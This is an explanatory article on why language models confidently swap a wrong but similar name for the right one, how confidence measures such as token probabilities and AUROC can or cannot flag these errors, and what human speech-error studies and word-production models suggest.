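# Why language models confidently substitute similar entities, and whether their confidence can flag the error

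## What a near-miss substitution is and what it means for confidence to flag it

A near-miss substitution is an error in which a speaker or a language model produces a wrong name that resembles the right one. At a rally in North Las Vegas in February 2024, Joe Biden, then US president, recalled what the French president, Emmanuel Macron, had asked him at a G7 meeting. According to the official transcript, *Remarks at a Campaign Rally in North Las Vegas, Nevada* (2024), Biden called him "Mitterrand, from Germany" and then added "I mean, from France", correcting the country but not the name. The Times of Israel's *Biden confuses Macron with dead French president Francois Mitterrand* (2024) noted that François Mitterrand led France until 1995 and died the next year.

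Language models, the programs behind chatbots, make errors that look much the same. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, which ocean the Java Trench belongs to, and it correctly answered "Indian Ocean". When they asked again with a different sample question and an instruction to keep replies grounded in facts, it answered "Pacific Ocean". The example confirms that a model can swap in a wrong name even when it can produce the right one, but they report no certainty score for the wrong answer, so it doesn't confirm that the model was confident.

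The correct name (Macron, Indian Ocean) is the target, and the name the model produced instead is the intruder. The two questions are why the model produces the intruder and whether anything about its confidence reveals the error.

Some cases are borderline. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked the open model OLMo-3-7B whether the drug antazoline treats allergic conjunctivitis. The model described a drug that constricts blood vessels, which is naphazoline; antazoline is an antihistamine. The model kept the correct name but substituted facts about a similar drug. Another apparent near-miss probably should not count. NDTV reported that in June 2025 Google's AI Overview said the Air India crash at Ahmedabad involved an Airbus A330, when the aircraft was a Boeing 787. But the user had typed "last airbus fatal crash", and the feature summarises search results, so the error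 reveals little about recall.

### Four kinds of likeness

An intruder can resemble its target in meaning, sound, spelling, or the tokens the two names share. Tokens are the chunks of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads and writes. The examples so far, and two more from *HACK*, combine the first three kinds of resemblance to different degrees.

| Target and intruder | Meaning | Sound | Spelling |
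|---|---|---|---|
| Macron, Mitterrand | same office | first consonant | first letter |
| Indian Ocean, Pacific Ocean | both oceans | only the word "Ocean" | only the word "Ocean" |
| polar bear, Arctic fox | both Arctic mammals | almost none | almost none |
| pentahedron, pentagon | both five-sided shapes | first two syllables | first five letters |
| antazoline, naphazoline | same chemical family | the ending | last seven letters |

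The sound and spelling columns are nearly the same because English names that look alike usually sound alike too. A resemblance in print therefore does not show that sound caused the error. Separating the effects of sound and spelling requires unusual pairs. "Kansas" and "Arkansas" look more alike than they sound, while "Leigh" and "Lee" sound identical but look rather different. Attributing an error to sound requires further care when a model was trained only on text, because it can learn about sound only from spelling or from writing that reflects pronunciation, such as rhymes.

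A wrong name can also resemble the right one by chance. A reader commenting on *Malaprop(er nouns)?*, a post about the Biden slip on the linguistics blog Language Log, found the mix-up less alarming because both names start with the same letter. That may be right, but one of Macron's seven predecessors under the Fifth Republic has a name beginning with M, so picking a predecessor at random would produce the same match one time in seven. A single example can't show whether the resemblance contributed to the error, so researchers use large collections of speech errors.

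Shared tokens are different from shared letters, because a model receives each token as a number, without the letters inside it. If a tokenizer (the program that cuts up the text) splits the two drug names as "ant-azoline" and "naph-azoline", they share a token. If it splits the first as "anta-zoline" instead, they share none, though the spelling is the same. Shared tokens may not explain why models confuse drug names. Mo and colleagues found no significant link between how much models rely on a drug's ending to identify it and how the tokenizer divides the name. Drugs in the same class also have similar names by design, because the World Health Organization's naming system assigns standard endings to classes of drug. A swap between two such names is therefore weak evidence for any one kind of similarity.

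### Slips and knowledge gaps

In 1977 the psycholinguists David Fay and Anne Cutler, quoted on Language Log, distinguished everyday word substitutions from the blunders of Mrs. Malaprop, a stage character who used wrong words because she did not know the right ones. The same distinction applies to model errors. An error is a slip if the speaker or model can produce the target under other conditions, and a knowledge gap if it occurs because the speaker or model never learned the target or cannot retrieve it at all.

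In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that such errors follow from the statistics of training. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model with only that training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

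A gap in knowledge can produce a near-miss as easily as a slip can. A model that has learned only that the Java Trench lies in some ocean will guess an ocean, so even a wrong guess will resemble the correct answer. Researchers therefore have to test whether an error is a slip, because the resemblance alone doesn't show it.

*HACK* separates slips from gaps in knowledge by asking each question repeatedly. Simhi and colleagues collected six answers per question, the model's top choice and five drawn with some randomness. They counted six right answers as knowledge and none as a gap. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Mistral-7B got 65% of questions right every time and 32% wrong every time. They then changed the wording around the questions each model knew and counted the resulting errors as slips. These occurred on 3 to 14% of those questions, depending on the model, the question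 set and the prompt.

To test the distinction between slips and gaps, the researchers shifted the model's internal activity towards the pattern typical of correct answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13 to 21% of slips but only 5 to 7% of gaps. The distinction therefore seems to reflect a real difference, although most slips were not corrected.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use a less demanding test for a slip. They reword the question and vary the instructions and the randomness, without adding hints. If any version yields the right answer, they label the error a "semantic illusion", which is close to a slip. If none does and the model never expresses doubt, they label it a "confabulation", which is close to a gap. The labels stabilize after about ten rewordings. More rewordings can still turn a gap into a slip, but not the reverse, so the count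 of gaps is an upper bound.

The threshold for classing an error as an illusion may be too low when the answer is a name. Among the errors classed this way, one model answered only 17% of the typical question's rewordings correctly, and the other 13%. Guessing could do as well when there are only a handful of plausible answers, as with oceans.

Even so, one of their results is important here. When the instructions didn't offer "I don't know" as an option, 62% of errors were illusions and 36% were confabulations. Adding a prompt that invited the model to say "I don't know" cut confabulations to 4%, and nearly all of the other confabulations became admissions of uncertainty. Illusions stayed about the same, at 64%. The invitation seems to help when the model lacks the knowledge to answer, but to do little to prevent slips.

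### Swaps and inventions

A near-miss substitution replaces one real entity with another. Models also invent names or accept invented ones. Mo and colleagues made up drugs such as "dimicillin", which combines a nonsense stem with a real drug-name ending, and found that models often described them as genuine medicines. Between 66 and 98% of the answers that accepted a made-up name expressed no doubt in words.

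In practice, the difference affects which checks catch the error. Looking up dimicillin in a drug register exposes the error immediately because the name isn't listed. The same check won't catch a mistaken use of naphazoline, which is listed. Similarly, a software package that exists but is the wrong one will install normally.

The two errors can occur together. Mo and colleagues read 70 answers that treated fictitious drugs as real and found that 79% contained claims traceable to actual drugs, so the models had filled in facts from similar drugs. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models with questions about nonexistent concepts, documents "silent substitution", in which a model answers about a different concept or slightly alters the name without mentioning it. Correcting for such cases changes the benchmark's overall error rate by less than half a percentage point, so they are a small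 part of the problem there. Error rates for invented names are a poor guide to how often models substitute one real name for another.

### How a model produces a name

A model builds a name one token at a time. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1.

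Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has only three possible tokens for its answer to the Java Trench question, and that "Indian" scores 3, "Pacific" 2 and "Atlantic" 0. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. If a change of wording raises the score of "Pacific" from 2 to 4, the probabilities become about 0.27 for "Indian", 0.72 for "Pacific" and 0.01 for "Atlantic". The wrong answer, "Pacific", now has about as much probability as the correct answer had before, because softmax calculates probabilities from the scores alone, regardless of which answer is true.

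The program can take the most probable token or draw one at random according to the probabilities. Before a random draw, it usually divides the scores by a number called the temperature, and values below 1 make the most probable token even more probable. At a temperature of 0.5, which *HACK* used for its five random answers, the probability of "Indian" rises from 0.71 to 0.88. A model with these probabilities would pass the six-out-of-six test about half the time, so the test can count a model as knowing the answer even when a competing token is fairly close, here at 0.26 before the temperature is applied.

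Most names span several tokens, and the probability of the whole name is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. This matters especially for near-misses, because similar names can start with the same token. If a tokenizer treats "penta" as a single token, then "pentahedron" and "pentagon" both start with it, and only the probability of the next token can distinguish them. Yet the first token's probability is a standard measure of certainty, used in *HACK* and elsewhere.

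### Signals, calibration and discrimination

"Confident" has two meanings in this literature. Kim and colleagues call an answer confident if its wording expresses no uncertainty, so a bare "Pacific Ocean" counts as confident regardless of its numerical score. Others use the word to refer to the score itself, which can come from three sources.

Token probabilities are the most direct measure of confidence. Researchers use the probability of the chosen token, its lead over the runner-up, or the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread across possible tokens. A variant that takes more compute samples several full answers and checks whether they mean the same thing. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's hidden state, the long list of numbers that represents each position in the text at each layer.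 Self-reports are the model's statements about its own certainty, in words or as a percentage.

A confidence score can be good in two ways. It is calibrated if it matches the success rate, so about 80% of answers scored 0.8 are right. It discriminates if right answers score higher than wrong ones. If a model scored every answer 0.7 and was right 70% of the time, its scores would be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that a model that knew nothing and spread its probability evenly over all possible texts would do perfectly on their measure of miscalibration. Conversely, if a model gave 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one, its scores would be badly calibrated but would always distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

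*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) reports a shift in Mistral-7B that shows why calibration and discrimination need separate treatment. About 20% of the base model's errors on known questions had a probability of 0.5 or more, while in the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or more. This shift makes calibration worse, but whether it also makes discrimination worse depends on how much the scores of the right answers rose.

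A confidence score's ability to separate wrong answers, such as substitutions, from right ones is called discrimination. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If three right answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have scores of 0.85 and 0.5, there are six pairs to compare. The 0.9 is higher than both wrong scores, while the 0.8 and the 0.6 are higher only than the 0.5. The right answer scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

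The wrong answer at 0.85 resembles a confident near-miss. A cut-off high enough to flag it would also flag two of the three right answers. Simhi and colleagues object to AUROC because it measures ranking over a whole set, so it can be high even when a group of high-certainty errors goes unflagged.

If near-miss substitutions are a small share of a model's errors, a confidence signal can have a high overall AUROC without detecting them. Suppose 90% of the errors score below every right answer, and the other 10% are near-miss substitutions that the signal can't distinguish from right answers. The overall AUROC is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95. So a published figure of 0.95 for wrong answers in general doesn't show that the signal detects these substitutions better than chance.

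## What collections of human speech errors show

Linguists have collected speech errors for more than half a century. Large collections let researchers test whether the word someone says by mistake resembles the intended word more often than it would by chance. Most of the word substitutions in these collections involve ordinary words, such as "dinner" for "lunch". Calling a child or a colleague by the wrong name is closer to substituting one real entity for another, but surveys of these errors depend on what people remember.

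### Errors caught by ear and on recordings

The older method of collecting speech errors, writing them down during conversation, favours errors that are easy to notice. *Malapropisms and the Structure of the Mental Lexicon* (Fay and Cutler, 1977) gives the example of "cabbot and carriage" for "carrot and cabbage", which far more listeners would notice than "home" for "house".

Newer collections start from recordings, which the collectors can replay. *Simon Fraser University Speech Error Database* (Alderete, 2025) describes the first large one, with over 10,000 English errors, 8,949 of them from recordings. Fourteen collectors with a month's training each listened to about 360 hours of podcasts. The team had begun by noting 1,112 errors in live conversation. Exchanges, in which two sounds or words trade places as in "cabbot and carriage", make up 0.57% of the errors from recordings but 1.2%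 of the whole database. This implies that about 6% of the errors from live conversation were exchanges, roughly ten times the rate in the recordings.

Even though they could replay the recordings, the collectors caught only about a third of the errors. They logged one every 2.43 minutes, while Alderete estimates that speakers made one at least every 48.5 seconds. *Investigating Perceptual Biases, Data Reliability, and Data Discovery* (Alderete and Davies, 2018) describes an earlier test in which eight collectors found different errors in the same recordings, but in similar proportions of each type. The proportions are therefore more reliable than the counts.

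That check would not reveal a bias that all listeners share, and they may well all tend to miss substitutions of similar words. If a speaker swaps one plausible word for another and carries on, listeners can't tell from the recording which word was intended. *A New Corpus of Lexical Substitution and Word Blend Errors* (Alderete, Baese-Berk and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,094 word substitutions from the same database, 80% of which the speakers had corrected. They had corrected 88% of substitutions when the intended and spoken words belonged to the same category, compared with 75% when the words' meanings were unrelated. This difference could mean that speakers are better at noticing same-category errors, or that listeners overlook the ones speakers leave uncorrected. The problem is worse with names, since a listener who doesn't know who governs France won't notice that "Mitterrand" is wrong.

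### Words that resemble the target only in sound

Fay and Cutler made the classic case that sound matters. From a collection of over 2,000 errors that Fay had compiled, they took the 397 word substitutions and set aside any that might have another explanation, such as a misplaced sound or a blend of two words. They also removed pairs with related meanings. That left 183 formal errors, such as "equivocal" for "equivalent". (They called these malapropisms.)

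Target and intruder belonged to the same word class in 99% of the pairs and had the same number of syllables in 87%. Stress could be meaningfully compared in 116 pairs, and 98% of those had the same pattern. English words often match in these ways by chance, so Fay and Cutler used 79 semantic errors as a baseline. Of these, 75% matched in number of syllables, a significantly lower share. Stress matched in 82% of the semantic errors where it could be compared, but there were only 27 of them.

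Linguists describe each speech sound by a set of features. "Cat" and "cad", for example, differ only in whether the vocal cords vibrate during the last consonant. Fay and Cutler took the 156 formal errors that matched the intended word in word class, syllables and stress, found the first sound that differed in each pair, and counted the features that separated the two sounds. The most common count was one, compared with four for semantic errors.

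From this, Fay and Cutler inferred that people have only one mental dictionary, the store that pairs each word's meaning with its sound. They proposed that it is arranged by sound and that speakers find words in it through a branching series of choices about meaning. A speaker starts from a meaning and a word class. If speakers had their own dictionary, arranged by meaning, a small mistake in looking up a word should produce one with a related meaning, and any likeness in sound would be accidental. A listener has to find the best match for a noisy signal, so it helps to have similar-sounding words side by side. The wrong words in the collection were what one would expect if speakers had picked a nearby word in a listener's dictionary.

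The data show that speakers substitute words that sound alike more clearly than they show that the mental dictionary is arranged by sound. Fay and Cutler admitted that they had no direct evidence for the branching path they proposed, and a network in which sounds pass activation back to words, as in Gary Dell's model, can produce the same errors without an ordered list. Hurford criticized their argument, and Cutler and Fay defended it in *One Mental Lexicon, Phonologically Arranged*.

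Their published list suggests that they didn't find similarity in sound just because they selected for it, since it includes "money" for "difference" and "problem" for "feeling". They were less reliable at removing errors with related meanings. They judged this by intuition and kept "miraculous" for "spectacular" and "read" for "teach", which many people would call related, so some of the 183 may be mixed errors. In *Frequency effects in malpropisms*, Raymond and Bell confirmed the main finding, the close resemblance in sound, using more than 300 errors.

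None of this closely resembles a confident swap of names. A listener can tell that something has gone wrong with "equivocal vectors" because the phrase is nonsense, but "Pacific Ocean" in place of "Indian Ocean" makes perfect sense.

### Likeness in meaning, and in both

The 1,094 substitutions from the podcast database are a better guide to errors that do make sense. Alderete and colleagues kept only nouns, verbs and adjectives. Two trained graduate students read each error in context and sorted it by how the two words' meanings were related. They agreed on 69% of their first choices, so Alderete judged all the errors as well. Two short words counted as alike in sound if they shared two sounds in the same order, and two longer words if they shared three.

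| Relation in meaning | Errors | Also alike in sound |
|---|---|---|
| Same category ("lunch", "dinner") | 245 (22%) | 18 |
| Same theme | 205 (19%) | 13 |
| Synonyms ("devoted", "dedicated") | 83 (8%) | 17 |
| One includes the other ("flowers", "plants") | 71 (6%) | 4 |
| Opposites | 46 (4%) | 5 |
| Unrelated | 444 (41%) | 176 |

Pairs such as two oceans or two French presidents belong in the top row, where only 18 of 245 pairs sounded alike. Most same-category errors in this corpus therefore involved no similarity in sound that the measure could detect, even though the measure is lenient. It would count Biden's slip between "Macron" and "Mitterrand" as a mixed error because, as many English speakers say them, both names contain an m, an r and an n in that order.

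The 57 mixed errors make up 5% of the total. Alderete and colleagues compare this with a chance rate of under half a percent, taken from earlier research, and conclude that mixed errors are clearly more common than chance. That comparison doesn't show that sound matters once a speaker has wrongly chosen a word with a related meaning. Of the 650 errors related in meaning, 9% also sounded like the intended word, but interpreting that figure requires knowing how often two related words meet the sound test by chance, which the article doesn't report.

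Speakers also make substitutions that aren't near-misses. In 167 cases, or 15%, the intruder resembled the target in neither meaning nor sound and didn't come from the surrounding conversation. Arnaud (1999) found a similar mix of types among the substitutions in a corpus of 2,400 French slips, including semantic, formal and mixed errors. The intruders strongly tended to keep the target's word class and grammatical gender.

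Theories predicted that speakers would sometimes substitute one synonym for another, but nobody was sure that listeners could detect these errors. The corpus contains 83 of them. In one, which is nearly a swap of names, a podcaster said "the Dark Ages" and changed it to "the Middle Ages". Synonyms make up a far larger share of blends, 36% of 106. In a blend, two words merge into one, as when "Papa" and "Dad" come out as "Pad". Blends have an advantage as evidence because parts of both words survive.

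### Calling people by the wrong name

Mark Liberman, writing on Language Log, knew of no technical term for swapping one proper name for another, but psychologists have studied these errors. *Parents Accidentally Substitute Similar Sounding Sibling Names More Often than Dissimilar Names* (Griffin and Wangerman, 2013) describes a 1992 experiment in which Brédart and Valentine asked people to say celebrities' last names as fast as they could. Participants often called one performer by another's name, such as "Monroe" for the mime Marcel Marceau, and the wrong name sounded like the right one more often than expected by chance. The experiment provides the comparison with chance that the podcast corpus lacks, and it involves real people whose names the participants were trying to retrieve.

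Griffin and Wangerman asked 334 adults how often a parent had called them by the name of the sibling closest in age. They surveyed adult children instead of parents so that they could include people who had never been called by the wrong name. Some respondents were undergraduates, and the rest came from mailing lists about language research. A fifth answered "never" and 16% answered "often". Of those who answered "never", 7% had a name that began with the same sound as the sibling's, compared with 24% of those who answered "often".

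Being of the same gender mattered more. Same-gender pairs made up 15% of the "never" group and 78% of the "often" group. In a statistical model that included the factors together, the odds ratio for more frequent mix-ups was 1.87 for a shared gender, 1.36 for a shared first sound and 1.35 for a shared last sound (1 means no association). The first-sound result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055). Syllable count and stress, which matched closely in Fay and Cutler's pairs, did not predict mix-ups. That may be because parents who mix up their children have started from the right category, whereas Fay and Cutler had removed every error with a link in meaning.

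All siblings belong to the same family, so the main part of the survey couldn't test whether category matters, but another question gives some indication. Of 121 people who recalled a parent using a name other than a sibling's, only two said it belonged to a person outside the family, and twenty said it belonged to a pet. Griffin and Wangerman suspect that the situation contributes, because people call out to pets and children in the same places and for the same reasons.

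*All my children* (Deffler, Fox and colleagues, 2016) compared category and sound more directly. It reports five surveys of over 1,700 undergraduates and online workers, including both people who had used a wrong name and people who had been called by one. Speakers mostly replaced a relative's name with another relative's and a friend's with another friend's. Similarity in sound had a smaller effect. Duke University's *Slips of the Lip Stay All in the Family* (2016) gives Michael and Mitchell as an example of names that begin the same way, and John and Bob as names that share only a vowel. According to a radio summary by WFIU and WTIU (2019), when people did confuse names across groups, the names were usually very similar, such as Kyle and Kylie. If that is right, sound matters most when the two people belong to different groups.

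The Psychonomic Society's *Roll calling the dog (but not the cat)?* reports that more than half the participants remembered being called by the wrong name, but typically only about once a month or once a year. People may remember amusing mix-ups, such as being called by the dog's name, better than dull ones.

Some people confuse the same two names for years. Brédart and Dardenne (2015), in *Similarities between the target and the intruder*, asked 181 staff and students at Liège whether they regularly confused two particular people's names, and collected one example from each of the 72 who made such errors aloud. They had been making these errors for five and a half years on average. In 70 of the 72 cases, the two people had the same kind of relationship to the speaker, and in 68 they were the same gender. In over 90% of cases, the speaker met them in similar or identical settings, but in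 more than three quarters, their faces looked little or nothing alike.

Because nearly every pair of names shared a category, Brédart and Dardenne couldn't compare the influence of category with that of sound. They did find that pairs with more sounds in common were mixed up more often. The odds ratio was 17 for going from no shared sounds to complete overlap, but the estimate is very imprecise, since with 72 cases its standard error implies a 95% range from about 2 to over 160. Speakers had also known the person whose name they said by mistake for longer, 12.8 years on average against 9.9 for the person they meant to name. But 54% of the speakers made the reverse error just as often, so the name known longer isn't always the one said by mistake.

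Together, the surveys suggest that speakers mostly confuse names within the same category, and that they are more likely to say a wrong name if it also sounds like the right one. Biden's other slips fit this pattern. A reader of Language Log recalled that he had said "Helmut Kohl", apparently meaning Angela Merkel. Both had led Germany, but their names sound nothing alike.

### Predicting which wrong word comes out

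The words around an error may also matter. Upadhye and Futrell (2025), in *Back to the Future*, built a statistical model to predict which word will appear as the intruder in natural speech. Its predictions are based on how available a word is in general, how well it matches what the speaker meant, and how predictable it is from the words before and after it. They measured predictability with a small language model, a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 that they trained from scratch on recorded conversations.

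A model like GPT-2 normally predicts a word only from what precedes it. Upadhye and Futrell therefore took a random word out of each training utterance and put it at the end, so that the model learned to predict it from both sides. They could then calculate how much the later words add to the earlier ones:

$$\log \frac{p(w \mid \text{before and after})}{p(w \mid \text{before})}$$

This quantity is called conditional pointwise mutual information. In their example, "It's not against the law to send alligators through the mail", suppose, with invented numbers, that "send" has a probability of 0.01 given only the words before it, and 0.40 once the model also has "alligators through the mail". The ratio is 40, and its natural logarithm is about 3.7. If the sentence had begun "I went to the post office to", "send" might already have had a probability of 0.40, and the later words might have raised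 it only to 0.50. The logarithm would then be about 0.2.

Words were more likely to intrude if they fitted the preceding context and less likely if they fitted the following context. Among the measures of context, conditional pointwise mutual information best predicted which word would intrude. Upadhye and Futrell suggest that this happens because the words already spoken make certain continuations easy to produce, whatever the speaker means, while the plan for the rest of the sentence keeps the speaker to the intended meaning. Error detection might also contribute to this pattern, because listeners may not notice a wrong word that fits the rest of the sentence, and speakers have less reason to stop and correct it.

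Upadhye and Futrell use GPT-2 to estimate how much information the context contains, but explicitly don't claim that speakers compute probabilities the way GPT-2 does. They studied human errors, mostly with ordinary words, so their result can't show that a language model makes substitutions for the same reasons.

### Inferred targets and missing baselines

All of these collections depend on knowing what the speaker meant to say. Fay and Cutler advised collectors to record the speaker's own account of it, but collectors working from podcasts can't ask the speaker. Speakers who correct themselves supply the intended word. For the 216 substitutions in Alderete and colleagues' corpus that speakers didn't correct, the analysts had to infer it from context.

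When analysts choose the target of an error, they can create the resemblance that the corpus is supposed to reveal. Alderete (2024), in *Simon Fraser University Speech Error Database (SFUSED) Cantonese*, adopts the principle that target and intruder are always related "in some concrete way". An analyst who prefers the target that most resembles the intruder guarantees some resemblance. The type of error can also be uncertain. Alderete estimates that about 6% of the word substitutions in the English database could be sound errors, and that 14% of the sound substitutions could be word-choice errors.

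Inferences about the cause of a political slip can be wrong. Language Log listed Donald Trump's "Nikki Haley" as a substitution for "Nancy Pelosi". A reader objected that Trump had been attacking Haley throughout and had drifted into a complaint he usually made about Pelosi. If so, he said the name he intended but made the wrong accusation. Another reader pointed out that a US president who names a former leader of Kazakhstan may not have heard about the successor, which would make the error a knowledge gap. Parents know their children's names, so the family studies largely avoid this difficulty.

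Raw error counts also mislead if they ignore how many chances there were for each kind of error. An Acoustical Society of America page analyzing 138 malapropisms shows more errors on common words than on rare ones, but people say common words more often and so have more chances to get them wrong. Similarly, Alderete and colleagues note that unrelated words may be the largest group of intruders only because they make up most of the vocabulary, and that same-category errors may outnumber synonym errors three to one because English has fewer synonyms.

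For names, the right baseline is the set of names the speaker might plausibly have said. Griffin and Wangerman found that 12% of their respondents had a name starting with the same sound as their closest sibling's, slightly more than random pairing would produce, presumably because some parents choose names that match. A parent who picked one of their children's names at random would therefore pick a similar-sounding one more often than someone picking from the names in the whole population.

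## How theories of word selection explain substitutions

Parents who use the wrong name mostly use another family member's, and they mix up names that sound alike somewhat more often. Theories of word production try to explain such patterns by describing how a speaker gets from a meaning to a single word. Psychologists developed these theories mainly from picture naming and slips on ordinary nouns, so applying them to the names of people or drugs takes some extrapolation. In all of them, several words become active at once, but they differ on whether a word's sounds can influence its selection and whether other active words slow that selection.

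### Dell's model, with "cat", "dog", "mat" and "rat"

In 1986, Gary Dell published the best-known theory in which sounds influence word choice. *A conflict-based model of speech error repairs in humans* (Burgess and Nozari, 2022) describes a later version, a network with three layers (features of meaning, words and speech sounds). Activation flows in both directions between neighbouring layers.

To name a cat, the simulation gives 10 units of activation to each of ten features of cats. Activation then spreads for eight time steps. At each step, every node loses part of its activation and receives some from the nodes connected to it:

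$$A(j,t+1) = (1-d)\,A(j,t) + \sum_i w_{ij}\,A(i,t) + \text{noise}$$

Here $A(j,t)$ is the activation of node $j$ at time $t$, $d$ is the share lost at each step (0.6), and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from node $i$ to node $j$ (0.04). After eight steps, the simulation selects the most active word and gives it a jolt of 100 units of activation. After eight more steps of spreading, it selects the most active first consonant, vowel, and last consonant.

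Suppose "dog" and "rat" each share three of the ten features with "cat", "mat" shares none, and there is no noise. In the first step, "cat" receives 10 × 10 × 0.04 = 4 units, "dog" and "rat" receive 1.2 each, and "mat" receives nothing.

In the second step, the words activate their sounds. The vowel and the final "t" get activation from both "cat" and "rat", so each receives (4 + 1.2) × 0.04 = 0.208. The "r" gets only 0.048, as does each sound in "dog".

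In the third step, the sounds send activation back to the words. "Rat" receives (0.048 + 0.208 + 0.208) × 0.04, or about 0.019, while "dog" receives about 0.006. "Mat" receives about 0.017, although its meaning is unrelated to cats.

These amounts are tiny compared with the activation from meaning, so "cat" normally wins. But sometimes noise gives another word more activation than "cat". "Dog" and "rat" get equal activation from meaning, so a small extra amount from sound makes "rat" the more likely error.

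Because of this feedback, the model predicts more mixed errors than would occur by chance. Suppose a tenth of the words related to a target in meaning also sound like it. If sound played no part in selection, about a tenth of meaning-related errors would be mixed, and feedback raises that share. Formal errors, such as "mat" for "cat", can arise in two ways. Feedback can cause the model to select the wrong word, or the model can select "cat" and then pick the wrong first consonant.

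In Burgess and Nozari's runs of this version, 96.9% of words were correct, 2.8% were semantic errors and 0.3% were other errors. About nine in ten errors were therefore semantic, a much larger share than in the podcast corpus. The simulation names one picture at a time, so it leaves out any effect of the surrounding conversation.

Language models lack this kind of feedback. For each token, computation runs through the layers in one direction, so a word's form can't send activation back to an earlier layer. Tokens already written do influence the next one, but by then the first part of the name is fixed. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) reports that LLaVA, a language model that also takes images, produced mixed errors, but not at the raised rate that Dell's model predicts.

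### The serial account and its selection ratio

The main rival theory, from Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer's (1999) *A theory of lexical access in speech production*, divides word production into stages that each pass their result to the next, and it has no feedback either. A speaker prepares a concept, selects a word, assembles its parts and sounds, and then articulates it. The sounds become available only after selection, so they can't affect which word the speaker selects.

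Different stages of speech production produce different errors. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, give "tennis bat" for "tennis racket" as a typical failure of word selection, and "fig beet" for "big feet" as a failure in arranging the sounds. Word selection fails this way because a concept activates related words along with its own. For example, the concept of a dog activates "cat", "bark" and "bone" as well as "dog".

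The serial account needs another explanation for the excess of mixed errors. Its defenders suggest that speakers check their words before saying them, and that "rat" passes the check more easily than "dog" because it resembles "cat" in both meaning and sound. On this view, speakers say "rat" more often because they catch it less often, not because they select it more often. Counts of spoken errors can't easily distinguish the two explanations, since both predict the same excess.

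WEAVER++, the computer model that implements the serial theory, uses a ratio that the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce introduced in 1959. If the speaker hasn't yet selected the target, the chance of selecting it in the next moment is its share of all the activation:

$$P(\text{target}) = \frac{a_{\text{target}}}{\sum_j a_j}$$

Suppose the target has an activation of 6 and two other words have 2 each. The chance of selecting the target is 6/10, or 0.6, per moment, and the average wait is about 1.7 moments. If one of the other words rises to 8 while the target stays at 6, the chance falls to 6/16, or 0.375, and the average wait grows to about 2.7 moments.

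Softmax has the same form as the selection ratio in WEAVER++, and the two formulas are identical if each activation $a_j$ equals $\exp(z_j)$, where $z_j$ is a language model's score for token $j$. In WEAVER++, the ratio governs when a word is selected, while a separate check confirms that the word matches the intended concept, so a substitution can occur only if that check fails. In a language model, softmax gives the probability of each token, and no equivalent check follows. The computation takes the same number of steps whether the leading token is far ahead or barely ahead.

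Kröger (2026), in *A Spiking Neural Model of the Mental Lexicon*, shows that simulated nerve cells can carry out a staged process like this. The model, which holds 613 German words, selects a word in a winner-take-all contest and then retrieves its sound form in a separate step. It succeeded on all eight words Kröger tested, but each test began with a complete concept, so the results don't show how a substitution would arise.

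### Do other active words slow the target?

Researchers disagree about whether selection is competitive. *Incremental Lexical Learning in Speech Production* (Oppenheim, 2011) compares competitive selection to sudden-death overtime, which lasts until one team is clearly ahead, so a strong opponent prolongs it. It compares non-competitive selection to a horse race, in which the winner's time depends only on its own speed. Either kind of selection can produce the wrong word, and the dispute is about how long selection takes.

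For decades, researchers tried to settle whether words compete for selection by timing people as they named pictures. People name a picture of a cow more slowly when ignoring the word "dog" than when ignoring an unrelated word, which suggests that related words compete. But ignoring "milk" can make them faster, which would be odd if every active word slowed selection. Mahon and colleagues (2007) argued that the delay comes from checks people make after selecting a word.

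Experiments without distracting words seemed to give better evidence. Howard and colleagues (2006) asked people to name a long series of pictures, such as goat, car, tomato, truck, horse. Each animal they named slowed their naming of the next by the same amount, whether two or eight unrelated pictures came in between. Howard's team reasoned that naming the goat strengthened the link between its meaning and its name, so "goat" competed more strongly when the horse appeared.

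Oppenheim, Dell and Schwartz (2010) offered an explanation that doesn't require competition during selection. In their model, each word combines two features. "Dog" is a mammal that lives on land, and "bat" is a mammal that flies. After each naming attempt, the model adjusts the connections from features to words:

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\, a_i(1-a_i)(d_i-a_i)\,a_j$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of the feature and $a_i$ is the activation of the word. The desired activation $d_i$ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other word, and the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.75. Suppose the picture shows a dog, and the activations are 1 for the "mammal" feature, 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "bat". The connection from "mammal" to "dog" grows by 0.75 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.047, and the connection from "mammal" to "bat" shrinks by the same amount. The connection to a word with an activation of 0.01 would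 barely shrink. Naming a dog therefore makes "bat" harder to retrieve next time, regardless of how selection works.

They ran the model with only the strengthening or only the weakening to find out which change mattered. Weakening alone slowed related words even when selection was not competitive, while strengthening alone slowed them only when selection was competitive, as in Howard's explanation.

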